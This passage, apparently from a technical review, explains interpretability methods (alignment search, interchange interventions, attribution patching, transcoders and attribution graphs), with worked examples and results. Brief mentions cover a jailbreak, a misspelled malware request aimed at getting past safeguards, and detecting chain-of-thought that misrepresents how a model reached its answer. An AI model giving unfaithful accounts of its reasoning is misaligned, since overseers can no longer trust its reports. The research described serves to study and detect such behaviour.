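The obvious high-level model has one variable for p and one for q. Suppose we align the variable for p with h1, and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the high-level model, p changes to its source value of 1 and q stays at 1, so the predicted output is "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.60 while h2 stays at 0.94, and the output is −0.26, which means "false".

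If we rotate the axes back by 20°, the two new coordinates are exactly p and q. We then replace the first coordinate with its value from the source, rotate the axes forward again, and get h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. The output is 0.08, which means "true", as predicted. Every swap succeeds with these coordinates, so the network implements the algorithm in the rotated coordinates rather than in its individual neurons.

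A high IIA score means little unless we know what a poor explanation would score on the same swaps. In this network, the combination above is the only failure among the 16 combinations of base and source for h1, so even the wrong alignment has an IIA of 94%. A network that always output "false" would score 75%, because the high-level model predicts "false" for 12 of the 16 combinations.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the rotation by training. For a layer with activations h, each swap computes

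h_new = R⁻¹(P₀ R h_base + P₁ R h_source)

R is the rotation. P₁ keeps the coordinates that should stand for the high-level variable, which come from the source, and P₀ keeps the rest, which come from the base. R⁻¹ turns the result back into ordinary activations, and the network continues from there. The procedure is:

1. Choose a high-level model, a layer, and the number of coordinates for each high-level variable.
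2. Use the high-level model to work out the correct answer for many combinations of base and source.
3. Adjust R by gradient descent until the network's answers after the swaps come as close as possible to these.

The weights of the network stay fixed throughout, so training changes only the alignment.

### An equality relation and a pair of words

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small three-layer ReLU network. The input was four objects w, x, y and z, each a random vector. The correct output was "true" if w = x and y = z both held or both failed, and "false" otherwise. For example, A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are "true", while A, B, C, C is "false". The network solved the task perfectly. The natural algorithm computes whether w equals x and whether y equals z, then compares the two truth values.

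In the first layer, DAS found an alignment for both truth values with an IIA of 100%. Of the many whole-neuron alignments tried, the best reached 60%, while the whole-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. Chance is about 50%. In the third layer, DAS did no better than about chance, so the network no longer kept the two truth values in a form that a rotation could separate.

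A high-level model with only the first truth value also reached an IIA of up to 99%. This is consistent with the result for the model with both truth values, because marginalising "y equals z" turns the larger model into the smaller one. A third model, which stored the identity of w and computed everything else in the last step, had an IIA between 49% and 55%.

The second experiment used BERT and pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car". A negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments", although sitars are instruments. The algorithm has one variable for whether there is a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. DAS again reached an IIA of 100% at the ninth layer, in the vector that BERT uses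 for its final answer, compared with 51% for the closest alignment with whole neurons.

In both experiments, Geiger and colleagues then looked for the blind spot in the addition example, where a swap of the whole of L1 can't tell a sum from a pair. They trained a second rotation inside the coordinates that DAS had found, to see whether these split into separate parts for the things being compared. For BERT they did. Swapping only the part for one word matched the predictions with an IIA of 97% to 98%. What had looked like a variable for entailment was, in their words, a "data structure" holding the two words, which later layers still had to compare. In the equality network the same test gave about 50%, which suggests that the network had worked out the relation and discarded the objects. (A rotation is a linear operation, so the objects might still be there in some more complicated code.)

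Geiger and colleagues would have misdescribed BERT if they had stopped at the first interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The high-level model correctly predicted the effect of every swap of the whole variable, but it placed the comparison too early in the computation.

The accuracies in both experiments were measured on the swaps used to train the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts. To see how much this training could achieve by itself, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which solved the equality task no better than chance. DAS could not raise the IIA when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were far larger than the 16 input numbers, because it had many more random mechanisms to search through. They take this as a sign that DAS can't create new behaviour, but the result in large layers also means that a high IIA is weaker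 evidence in a very wide network than in a narrow one. This matters for language models, which have very wide layers. Wu and colleagues scaled DAS up to one with 7 billion parameters in 2023.

### Training the network to fit the algorithm

DAS keeps the network fixed and looks for an alignment. In interchange intervention training, developed in 2022, researchers instead choose the high-level model and the alignment in advance, then train the network's weights until swaps at the chosen places give the predicted answers. To make L1 hold x + y, for example, they would run the swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) during training and penalise the network for any answer other than 12.

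Both methods use the same training loss, which according to Geiger and colleagues reaches its minimum when the high-level model is an abstraction of the network under the alignment. But a high IIA after interchange intervention training shows only that the training worked, not how a network trained in the ordinary way would have solved the task. The method is useful for building a network with a known internal structure, which can then serve as a test case for methods like DAS.

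### Features that share neurons

DAS relied on the theory of constructive abstraction, which required a separate group of neurons for each high-level variable. But the rotation in DAS spreads each variable across all the neurons. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, extends the theory to cover this case.

Besides ordinary interventions, they allow any edit that takes a variable's old function and returns a new one, which includes changing one part of a value and leaving the rest alone. Not every edit of this kind counts as setting a variable, so they ask which families of edits follow the two rules that ordinary interventions follow:

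- If two interventions set different variables, their order makes no difference.
- If two interventions set the same variable, the later one cancels the earlier one.

Setting the digits of a number follows both rules. Starting from 472, we can set the hundreds digit to 1 and the tens digit to 9 in either order and get 192. Setting the tens digit to 9 and then to 5 gives the same result as just setting it to 5. So the digits behave like separate variables, although the number is a single quantity. Reversing a truth value breaks the second rule, because doing it twice restores the original value.

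A family of edits that follows the rules works exactly like ordinary interventions on some new set of variables. Swapping rotated coordinates is one such family, and it gives a precise meaning to the common claim that a network's features are spread across its neurons. One translates the network into the new variables, such as the sum and difference of h1 and h2 in the two-path network, without losing information, and then applies constructive abstraction to the translated network.

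### Other methods as special cases

Geiger and colleagues use this theory to describe many other methods for studying networks, including several from the previous section. Activation patching is an interchange intervention on the network. Path patching is a recursive interchange intervention, because the value patched into the receiver comes from a run that already contained a swap.

Each method also corresponds to a high-level model with a particular graph. Causal mediation analysis corresponds to a chain of three variables, input → mediator → output. No arrow bypasses the mediator, so the model fits exactly only if the mediator carries the input's whole effect on the output. Ablation, which removes a component, corresponds to a graph in which two variables each have an arrow to the output. LIME, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs, corresponds to a chain with no intermediate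 variable.

These graphs are much less specific than an algorithm. If a researcher changes x from 1 to 4 in the adding network and finds that L1 mediates the whole effect, L1 must carry information about x. But it could hold x alone, x + y or the complete sum, since all three would raise the output from 6 to 9 when L1 comes from the run on (4, 2, 3). Taking L1 from the run on (4, 5, 6) instead tests the hypothesis that it holds x + y, because the output should then be 12, compared with 9 for x alone and 15 for the complete sum.

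## Graphs whose edges are attribution scores

Interchange interventions and ACDC's circuit search both need a new run of the network for every swap, but one backward pass computes a gradient for every activation. Many researchers therefore keep the internal causal graph and use attribution to calculate its edge weights.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching without making the swap. Let y(a) be the output as a function of one activation a. For a replacement value a′ close to a, the first-order Taylor approximation gives

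y(a′) − y(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂y/∂a

The researcher runs both prompts once to record a and a′ for every component, then makes one backward pass through the original run to get all the gradients. These three passes cover the whole network, and *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this efficiency as the reason recent work on circuits turned to gradients.

In the two-path network, the output is y = h1 − h2, so the gradient of y with respect to h1 is 1. At the input (3, 1), the estimated effect of replacing h1 = 4 with 6 is (6 − 4) × 1 = 2, the same as the effect found by patching.

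The estimate is wrong for x1. At (3, 1) the gradient for x1 is zero because its effects through h1 and h2 cancel, so the predicted effect of replacing x1 = 3 with 0 is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. The replacement actually lowers h1 from 4 to 1, h2 from 2 to 0, and y from 2 to 1. The gradient at x1 = 3 does not capture that h2 switches off once x1 drops below 1.

Averaging the gradient over the path from 3 to 0 corrects this. The gradient is 0 from 3 down to 1, and 1 from there to 0, where only h1 is active. The average is 1/3, and (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, the true change. Integrated gradients uses this calculation, and Hanna and colleagues applied it inside the network in 2024 to deal with such failures. It needs several backward passes instead of one. Scoring many components in the same few passes requires moving them all together, so each score is a share of the joint change rather than the effect of patching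 that component alone.

### From neurons to features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, possibly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It learns a large dictionary of directions v1, v2, … and approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ f1·v1 + f2·v2 + …

where almost all the strengths f are zero on any one input. Each direction with its strength is a feature.

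Marks and colleagues used such features as the nodes of graphs they call sparse feature circuits. Their method estimates each feature's effect on the output by attribution patching, which multiplies the change in the feature's strength by the gradient along its direction. It keeps the features with large effects, then scores the edges between them in a similar way. The part of x that the dictionary fails to reconstruct stays in the graph as an error term. Marks and colleagues applied the method to subject-verb agreement, where a language model must choose between a singular and a plural verb.

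A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in the network, but not the computation between two points. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) explain in *DifFRACT* that a sparse autoencoder feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes the feature's influence difficult to follow through the next MLP. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP's output from its input through sparse features. These features replace the MLP's computation, and their connections to earlier and later features are explicit.

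### Building a graph for one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to build attribution graphs for language models at the AI company Anthropic. An attribution graph covers one prompt and, usually, one predicted token. The method has six steps:

1. **Train a transcoder.** In their cross-layer version, each feature reads a token's vector at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and active features.
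2. **Build a replacement model.** The transcoder features take the place of the MLPs, and the attention layers stay as they were.
3. **Adjust it to the prompt.** The researchers freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the scaling factors that normalise the vectors. They also add back the transcoder's reconstruction errors as constants.
4. **Calculate the edges.** The weight of an edge from source s to target t is A = a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is its effective linear weight on t, added up over all direct routes.
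5. **Prune the graph.** The nodes and edges with little influence on the output go.
6. **Intervene.** The researchers change features in the original model and compare the results with the graph's predictions.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the figures were 30 million and 235.

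After step 3, the adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, because the constants make up for every error. The match is therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the adjusted model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may differ from it elsewhere.

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. The edges into a feature therefore add up to its value before the activation function. The two-path network needs no transcoder, so we can treat its neurons as the features and read off the graph at (3, 1):

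| Target | Edge from x1 or h1 | Edge from x2 or h2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 |
| h2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 2 |
| y | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × (−1) = −2 | 2 |

Adding the contributions along every path gives 3 − 3 = 0 for x1 and 1 + 1 = 2 for x2. These scores match those from integrated gradients, but the graph also shows the two paths from x1 whose contributions cancel.

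A real graph has four kinds of node: prompt tokens, active features, errors and possible output tokens. Error nodes have arrows out but none in, since nothing in the graph explains them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, which is why pruning is necessary. To measure influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. The sum over paths of every length is

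B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. In the two-path network this gives x1 three-quarters of the influence on y, because absolute values can't cancel. Pruning therefore keeps x1, as it should in a graph meant to show mechanism.

With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand into "supernodes" to make it readable.

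Anthropic later released an open-source library for building these graphs. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the inside of language models.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows one route that computes the last digit and two others that estimate the size of the answer with different precision. On the first route, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The other two routes place the sum around 92, and the three routes together give 95.

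Ameisen and colleagues call the features for pairs of endings "lookup table" features. The network needs something like them because detecting a particular sum takes an intermediate step. If a feature takes the two numbers directly as input, its value before the activation function is a sum of one term for each number. Its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must then also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, although neither equals 5.

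To check the graph, the researchers set groups of features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disabled the last-digit route and left the size estimates mostly intact. The model then answered 98, keeping the tens digit but changing the last digit as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The experiments are stronger evidence for separate routes than for any exact account of the arithmetic.

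The researchers could check every feature on all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100. Earlier, they had labelled features from ordinary text examples and made many mistakes. For example, they thought the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was a feature for any sum ending in 5. Such mistakes are harder to catch for concepts like refusal or harm, where no complete list of cases exists.

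### A graph of a substitute model

The main objection to attribution graphs is that they describe a substitute model on one prompt, not the network itself. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this, and measured the difference in several ways:

- **Outputs.** Without the corrections for a particular prompt, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence.
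- **Links between features.** The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing one feature on another in the original model.
- **Responses to changes.** One layer after an intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

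These figures make a single link more trustworthy than a long chain of them.

The cross-layer transcoder also has a different causal structure from the network it imitates. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model builds up the signal step by step.

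Because attention is frozen, attribution graphs also don't show why a model attends to a particular token. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the first "Aunt". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not how the model located that word. It would also miss much of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, where some heads influence where others attend. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

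Error nodes can also hide the computation. One graph was for a malware request that used strange spellings to try to get past the model's safeguards. Almost all the nodes at the distorted words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led the model to refuse.

The reply to the objection is that researchers use a graph to form hypotheses, which they then test in the original model. The first tests were coarse, because Ameisen and colleagues changed whole groups of features, kept attention frozen and usually reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran a larger test and let attention change in response. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph for this prompt, features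 for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which lead to "Austin".

Birardi and Paulo automatically grouped features according to which words activated them across a few related prompts. They suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, and counted the intervention as a success if the model named the second state's capital. The control used the same number of features from the same layers, chosen at random from outside the relevant groups.

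| Question | Swaps | Success with grouped features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A second control for the state capitals used the features with the most influence in the graph, whatever their meaning. Only 4.2% of those swaps succeeded, so high influence alone doesn't explain the result. For the 49 swaps into Texas, where a human-made grouping also existed, 40 swaps succeeded with the automatic groups and 38 with the human-made ones.

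These results are good evidence that the labelled features have the expected effects in the real model, but weaker evidence about the order of the steps. Birardi and Paulo searched for a suitable strength and counted a swap as successful if any combination of city, state and capital features worked. Amplifying features for "Austin" can produce "Austin" without involving Texas.

### Neurons with automatic descriptions

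Arora and colleagues use MLP neurons as nodes, so they don't need the trained substitute. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that circuits of neurons can be about as sparse as circuits of learned features. Their method leaves the original model's forward pass unchanged and simplifies only the backward pass, treating nonlinear functions as constant multipliers and blocking gradients through the attention patterns. A neuron's score is its activation times the gradient of the summed scores of the five most likely next tokens. The graph keeps neurons whose scores exceed 0.5% of that sum. The graph has no reconstruction errors, but it is still a linear approximation around one prompt.

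Their system, ADAG, also automates the interpretation:

1. It gives each neuron two profiles, one of how much each prompt token contributes to the neuron and one of how much the neuron contributes to each possible output.
2. It groups neurons that have similar profiles of both kinds.
3. A language model proposes descriptions of each group, and another predicts the profile from each description. ADAG keeps the description with the best predictions.

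In the two-path network, h1 and h2 have input profiles of (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.8. Their contributions to y, 4 and −2, have opposite signs, so their output similarity is negative. ADAG sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the input and output similarities, so the overall similarity is zero and the neurons don't count as alike. This is useful because changing a group of neurons with opposing contributions could have little effect.

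Arora and colleagues tested the descriptions on the state-capitals task with Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The correlation between predicted and true scores averaged 0.77 for automatic descriptions and 0.78 for human ones on input profiles, and 0.81 for automatic descriptions and 0.65 for human ones on output profiles. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the automatic descriptions, because ADAG selected each of them from several candidates using the same measure. The researchers also report that ADAG found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safety training, and that these groups could be used to steer the model's harmful medical advice.

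### Graphs for image generation

Mazur and colleagues extended transcoder graphs to FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into a picture in four steps. The model processes text and image patches in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains only the value of one feature, such as a feature for a cat's eyes, at one place and step.

The text stream's share of the attribution, averaged over 20 target features, fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Earlier research had found that such models rely on the prompt mainly at the start. An intervention also supported this pattern. Suppressing text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, while suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it.

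A harder test used objects with a typical colour. When asked for a white stop sign, the model often draws a red one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red, either alone or with three other features chosen by different methods. They used eight prompts with 30 random starting points each. An annotator judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced them.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
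|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red and the three most often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red and three chosen from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage over co-activation in producing the right colour was not statistically significant, but the companion features chosen using the graph destroyed fewer objects. Choosing features by how often they are active together requires no graph, so tracing brought only a modest practical gain in this case.

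These graphs also leave a lot unexplained. For targets in the image stream, features accounted for 46% of the value being explained and error nodes for 30%. For targets in the text stream, features accounted for 84%. Building one graph took up to about 40 minutes on a high-end processor, and the case studies came from an exploratory search through about 150 graphs.

### Graphs whose nodes are tokens

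Other studies use attribution graphs to look for patterns across many answers. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) traced answers from a language model given relevant documents. They added up the scores of internal features at each token to get a graph of influence between tokens, and compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three question sets. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and depended less on a single dominant node. The comparison is observational, and easier questions could account for some of the difference.

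*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares graphs of a model's computation with its written reasoning to find reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Tracing every token of a long response would take too much computation, so the method traces only a few informative tokens in each sentence.

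Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use the name "attribution graph" for a different object. In their method, CAGE, the nodes are the tokens or sentences of the prompt and the response, and none are internal features. An existing attribution method scores how much each earlier sentence influenced each generated one. CAGE sets negative scores to zero, scales the scores for each generated sentence so that they add up to 1, and combines them along all paths back to the prompt.

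Suppose a model writes an intermediate result based entirely on prompt sentence A. Its answer then depends 60% on that result and 40% on prompt sentence B. CAGE gives A a score of 0.6 and B a score of 0.4. A method that counts only the prompt's direct influence on the answer gives A a score of 0.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with such direct scores using deletion tests on whole prompt sentences. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on a fact-retrieval task and a question-answering task, by 11% on average, and in all 40 on mathematics problems, by 16% on average. The comparisons share data and models, so they are not independent, and a few margins were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185.

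CAGE also did better in 17 of 20 tests of whether the scores covered all the sentences needed to solve a mathematics problem. These tests evaluate input attribution for long responses, which VTRACE also addresses. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction of how influence spreads through the text, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. Because CAGE discards negative scores, it can't show one sentence counteracting another.

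## Whether input scores can show how a network computes

Attribution graphs apply attribution to a network's internal parts. Input scores often use the same arithmetic but cover only the inputs. The first disagreement between proponents of the two approaches is whether input scores can reveal a network's mechanism, the steps by which it gets from input to output.

### A chain of two variables

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues argue that methods that measure only a network's behaviour cannot show how it computes. A network's behaviour is its function from inputs to outputs, and any such function fits a causal model with just two variables, an input and an output, joined by one arrow. A method that measures only behaviour therefore tests only this two-variable model, however detailed its explanation looks.

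Their main example is LIME. Its simple model g might be a decision tree with several intermediate steps, but LIME judges how well g fits the network F by an average over nearby inputs:

error = (1/|Δ|) Σ distance(F(z), g(z))

The sum runs over every z in Δ, the set of nearby inputs. The formula contains no hidden neuron of F and no intermediate step of g. If two networks have the same outputs on Δ, every candidate g has the same error for both, so LIME's formula gives no basis for explaining them differently.

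An invented example shows what this leaves out. The two-path network computes y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with hidden neurons h1 and h2. A second network, the one-neuron network, has a single hidden neuron and a direct connection from x2 to the output:

k = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = 2·x2 − k

When neither input is negative, both networks output 2·x2 if x1 is at least as large as x2, and x1 + x2 otherwise. At (3, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), both therefore get integrated gradients of (0, 2), Shapley values of (0.5, 1.5) and occlusion scores of (1, 2). Their scores also match for any other non-negative input and baseline, because these methods then evaluate the networks only where their outputs are the same.

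Interventions on the hidden neurons separate the networks at once:

| Intervention | y at (3, 1), before and after | y at (1, 3), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Set h2 to 0 in the two-path network | 2, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Set k to 0 in the one-neuron network | 2, 2 | 4, 6 |

The networks also differ in how they process x1. Raising x1 from 3 to 5 changes both h1 and h2 in the two-path network, but the two effects cancel. In the one-neuron network, k stays at zero, so the change has no effect beyond the input layer. Input scores cannot distinguish these two cases.

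The argument applies only to methods whose scores depend solely on the function a network computes. DeepLIFT's scores differed between two networks that compute the same function, so they depend partly on the implementation. But nobody could infer the arrangement of the neurons from a score of 1.5 instead of 2.

The arithmetic of attribution is not the limit either, since integrated gradients can score hidden neurons as well as inputs, as Geiger and colleagues point out. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, the score for h2 is (2 − 0) × (−1) = −2. Subtracting that from the output gives 2 − (−2) = 4, the result of the intervention in the table. The score for k is 0, which is also correct. More generally, if the baseline for a hidden layer comes from a run on another input, the scores add up to the original output minus the output after an interchange intervention on that layer. Making the swap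 directly is a faster way to find this difference than computing an integral.

Scores that depend only on the function a network computes are provably the same for any two networks that compute the same function, so no experiment on these scores could reveal a difference between the two.

### Two neurons with the same score

Giving each hidden neuron a single score still leaves out part of how the network computes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds four numbers. One hidden neuron adds the first two inputs, another adds the last two, and the output is the sum of both. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), each hidden neuron has the value 7 and the output is 14. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each of these neurons a score of 7.

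The equal scores are correct, since each neuron supplies half of the output, but the neurons have different roles. If we copy the first neuron's value from a run on (0, 0, 5, 2), the output falls to 7, whereas copying the second neuron's value from that run leaves it at 14. Geiger and colleagues use the example to show how little we can learn from a single number, and they say it does not expose a flaw in integrated gradients.

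More attribution scores would distinguish the two neurons. On the input (3, 4, 1, 1), the neurons score 7 and 2. We can also score each input's contribution to each neuron, which on the input (3, 4, 5, 2) gives (3, 4, 0, 0) for the first neuron and (0, 0, 5, 2) for the second. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. The example is therefore evidence against relying on one score per neuron on one input, but much weaker evidence against using attribution to build a graph.

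### Three methods on one language network

The same paper reports the experiment on logical inference over quantified sentences, which used interchange interventions to find parts of a tree-shaped algorithm in BERT. It compares those interventions with integrated gradients and with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues construct a network with three hidden neurons, which hold i + j, i + j + k and k. The output depends only on the second neuron, so changing the first has no effect on it. A probe still finds i + j perfectly in the first neuron, whereas integrated gradients would correctly give that neuron a score of zero.

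The researchers used 12,800 examples to train probes on BERT to identify the relation between aligned phrases in the two sentences. For the object noun phrases, the probes succeeded at nearly every location tried, whereas interchange interventions succeeded at only a few. The researchers also subtracted each probe's accuracy on a control task with random labels, to correct for memorisation. This left the overall pattern unchanged for noun phrases but brought the scores for quantifiers and negation close to zero, because there are so few of these words that a probe can memorise their random labels too.

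For integrated gradients, the researchers chose sentence pairs that differ at exactly one position, such as "sleepy" in one sentence and "hungry" in the other. They expected the network to rely most on that position, which on average had a higher attribution than a randomly chosen matching position (p < 0.00001). They report that attributions were large at locations where interchange interventions worked and small where the interventions failed.

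The two methods agree only loosely about where the important information is. They agree about which words matter, but the experiment hardly tests whether they agree about layers. The reported attributions cover only BERT's first layer, because in later layers the importance concentrates on the token that feeds the classifier, while the best location for the object noun phrases was in the fourth layer. Computing attribution scores for every location that the interventions covered, and publishing their correlation with the intervention results, would settle whether the methods agree about layers.

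Even a high correlation would not show what a location represents. If a location above an adjective has a large score, the network might be storing the adjective there, the relation between two adjectives, or the relation between whole noun phrases. The interchange interventions tested the last hypothesis directly by swapping in a different relation and checking the predicted answer. The hypothesis held on only part of the 1,000 sampled examples.

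### Scores and nearby changes

A user may want to know only how the output would respond to a different input, without needing to know how the network computes it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that many input scores can fail to show this too.

They consider a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within some distance δ of its present value. The user might ask whether the output rises or falls as a loan applicant's income increases, or whether it would change at all if someone altered the watermark on an X-ray. The user sees the scores for this input and has to choose between two such possibilities.

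The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if the network is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take values beyond the interval of interest, and the baseline puts some weight on values outside it. A black image usually meets this condition.
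- The class of possible networks is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any proposed way inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition when the proposed behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

Suppose that the user must tell rising networks from falling ones. Let p be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the rising networks, and q the lowest over all the falling ones. Then for any rule that uses only the scores,

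p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves this, with p and q both at one half.

The reason is easiest to see with one input u, a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Completeness forces the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, whatever happens in between:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Behaviour near u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| min(2u, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Flat |
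| min(4u, 3 − 2u) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Falls |

A score of zero can also mislead, because the function min(2u, 2 − 2u) receives that score yet falls steeply near 1. With more inputs, linearity allows the same construction for a single feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any score, some network in the class has that behaviour and receives that score.

People do draw such conclusions from scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

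The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might never produce the functions in the table. A proof and an experiment address this objection. The proof covers a very simple family, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of the score at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the actual slope between 25% and 50% of the time. The experiment used eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset and chose 20 test examples. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the network's response.

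SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image test was severe because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people usually read a heatmap by region. Repeating the experiment with whole regions, on the large networks people use, would show how much of the failure carries over to practice.

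None of this supports causal graphs of hidden neurons in particular. The theorem is about input-output behaviour, and the remedy Bilodeau and colleagues propose, changing the feature and running the network again, also needs only inputs and outputs. They prove that repeated runs can detect sensitivity to a feature as reliably as the user likes, provided there is a limit on how fast the output can change. For a network whose output changes no faster than its input, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting a response of 0.01 within a distance of 0.05 using five runs. The number of runs grows quickly as more features are checked jointly, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

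The theorem does not apply to gradients because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients correctly detect sensitivity to small enough changes, but a gradient alone does not show how small the changes must be. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the functions that the model could be computing. Gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative when the model could be any decision tree. They also derive conditions on the functions under which such explanations become informative, so a user can answer the objections from both papers by showing that the network is simple enough.

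*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar name but a different subject. It proves that when features are correlated with one another, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### Randomising the network

An older test asks for much less than mechanism or prediction. It checks whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two versions:

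1. Replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compare the heatmaps before and after.
2. Train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them, and compare its heatmaps with those of the properly trained network.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient by discarding negative values at each ReLU, gave almost the same heatmap no matter how much of the network was random. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp boundaries in an image without using any network. A person could easily mistake such a heatmap for a good explanation, because people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's edges.

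With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after the researchers randomised the weights in several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation between the sizes of the original and new scores stayed high. But when they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the input's shape remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless.

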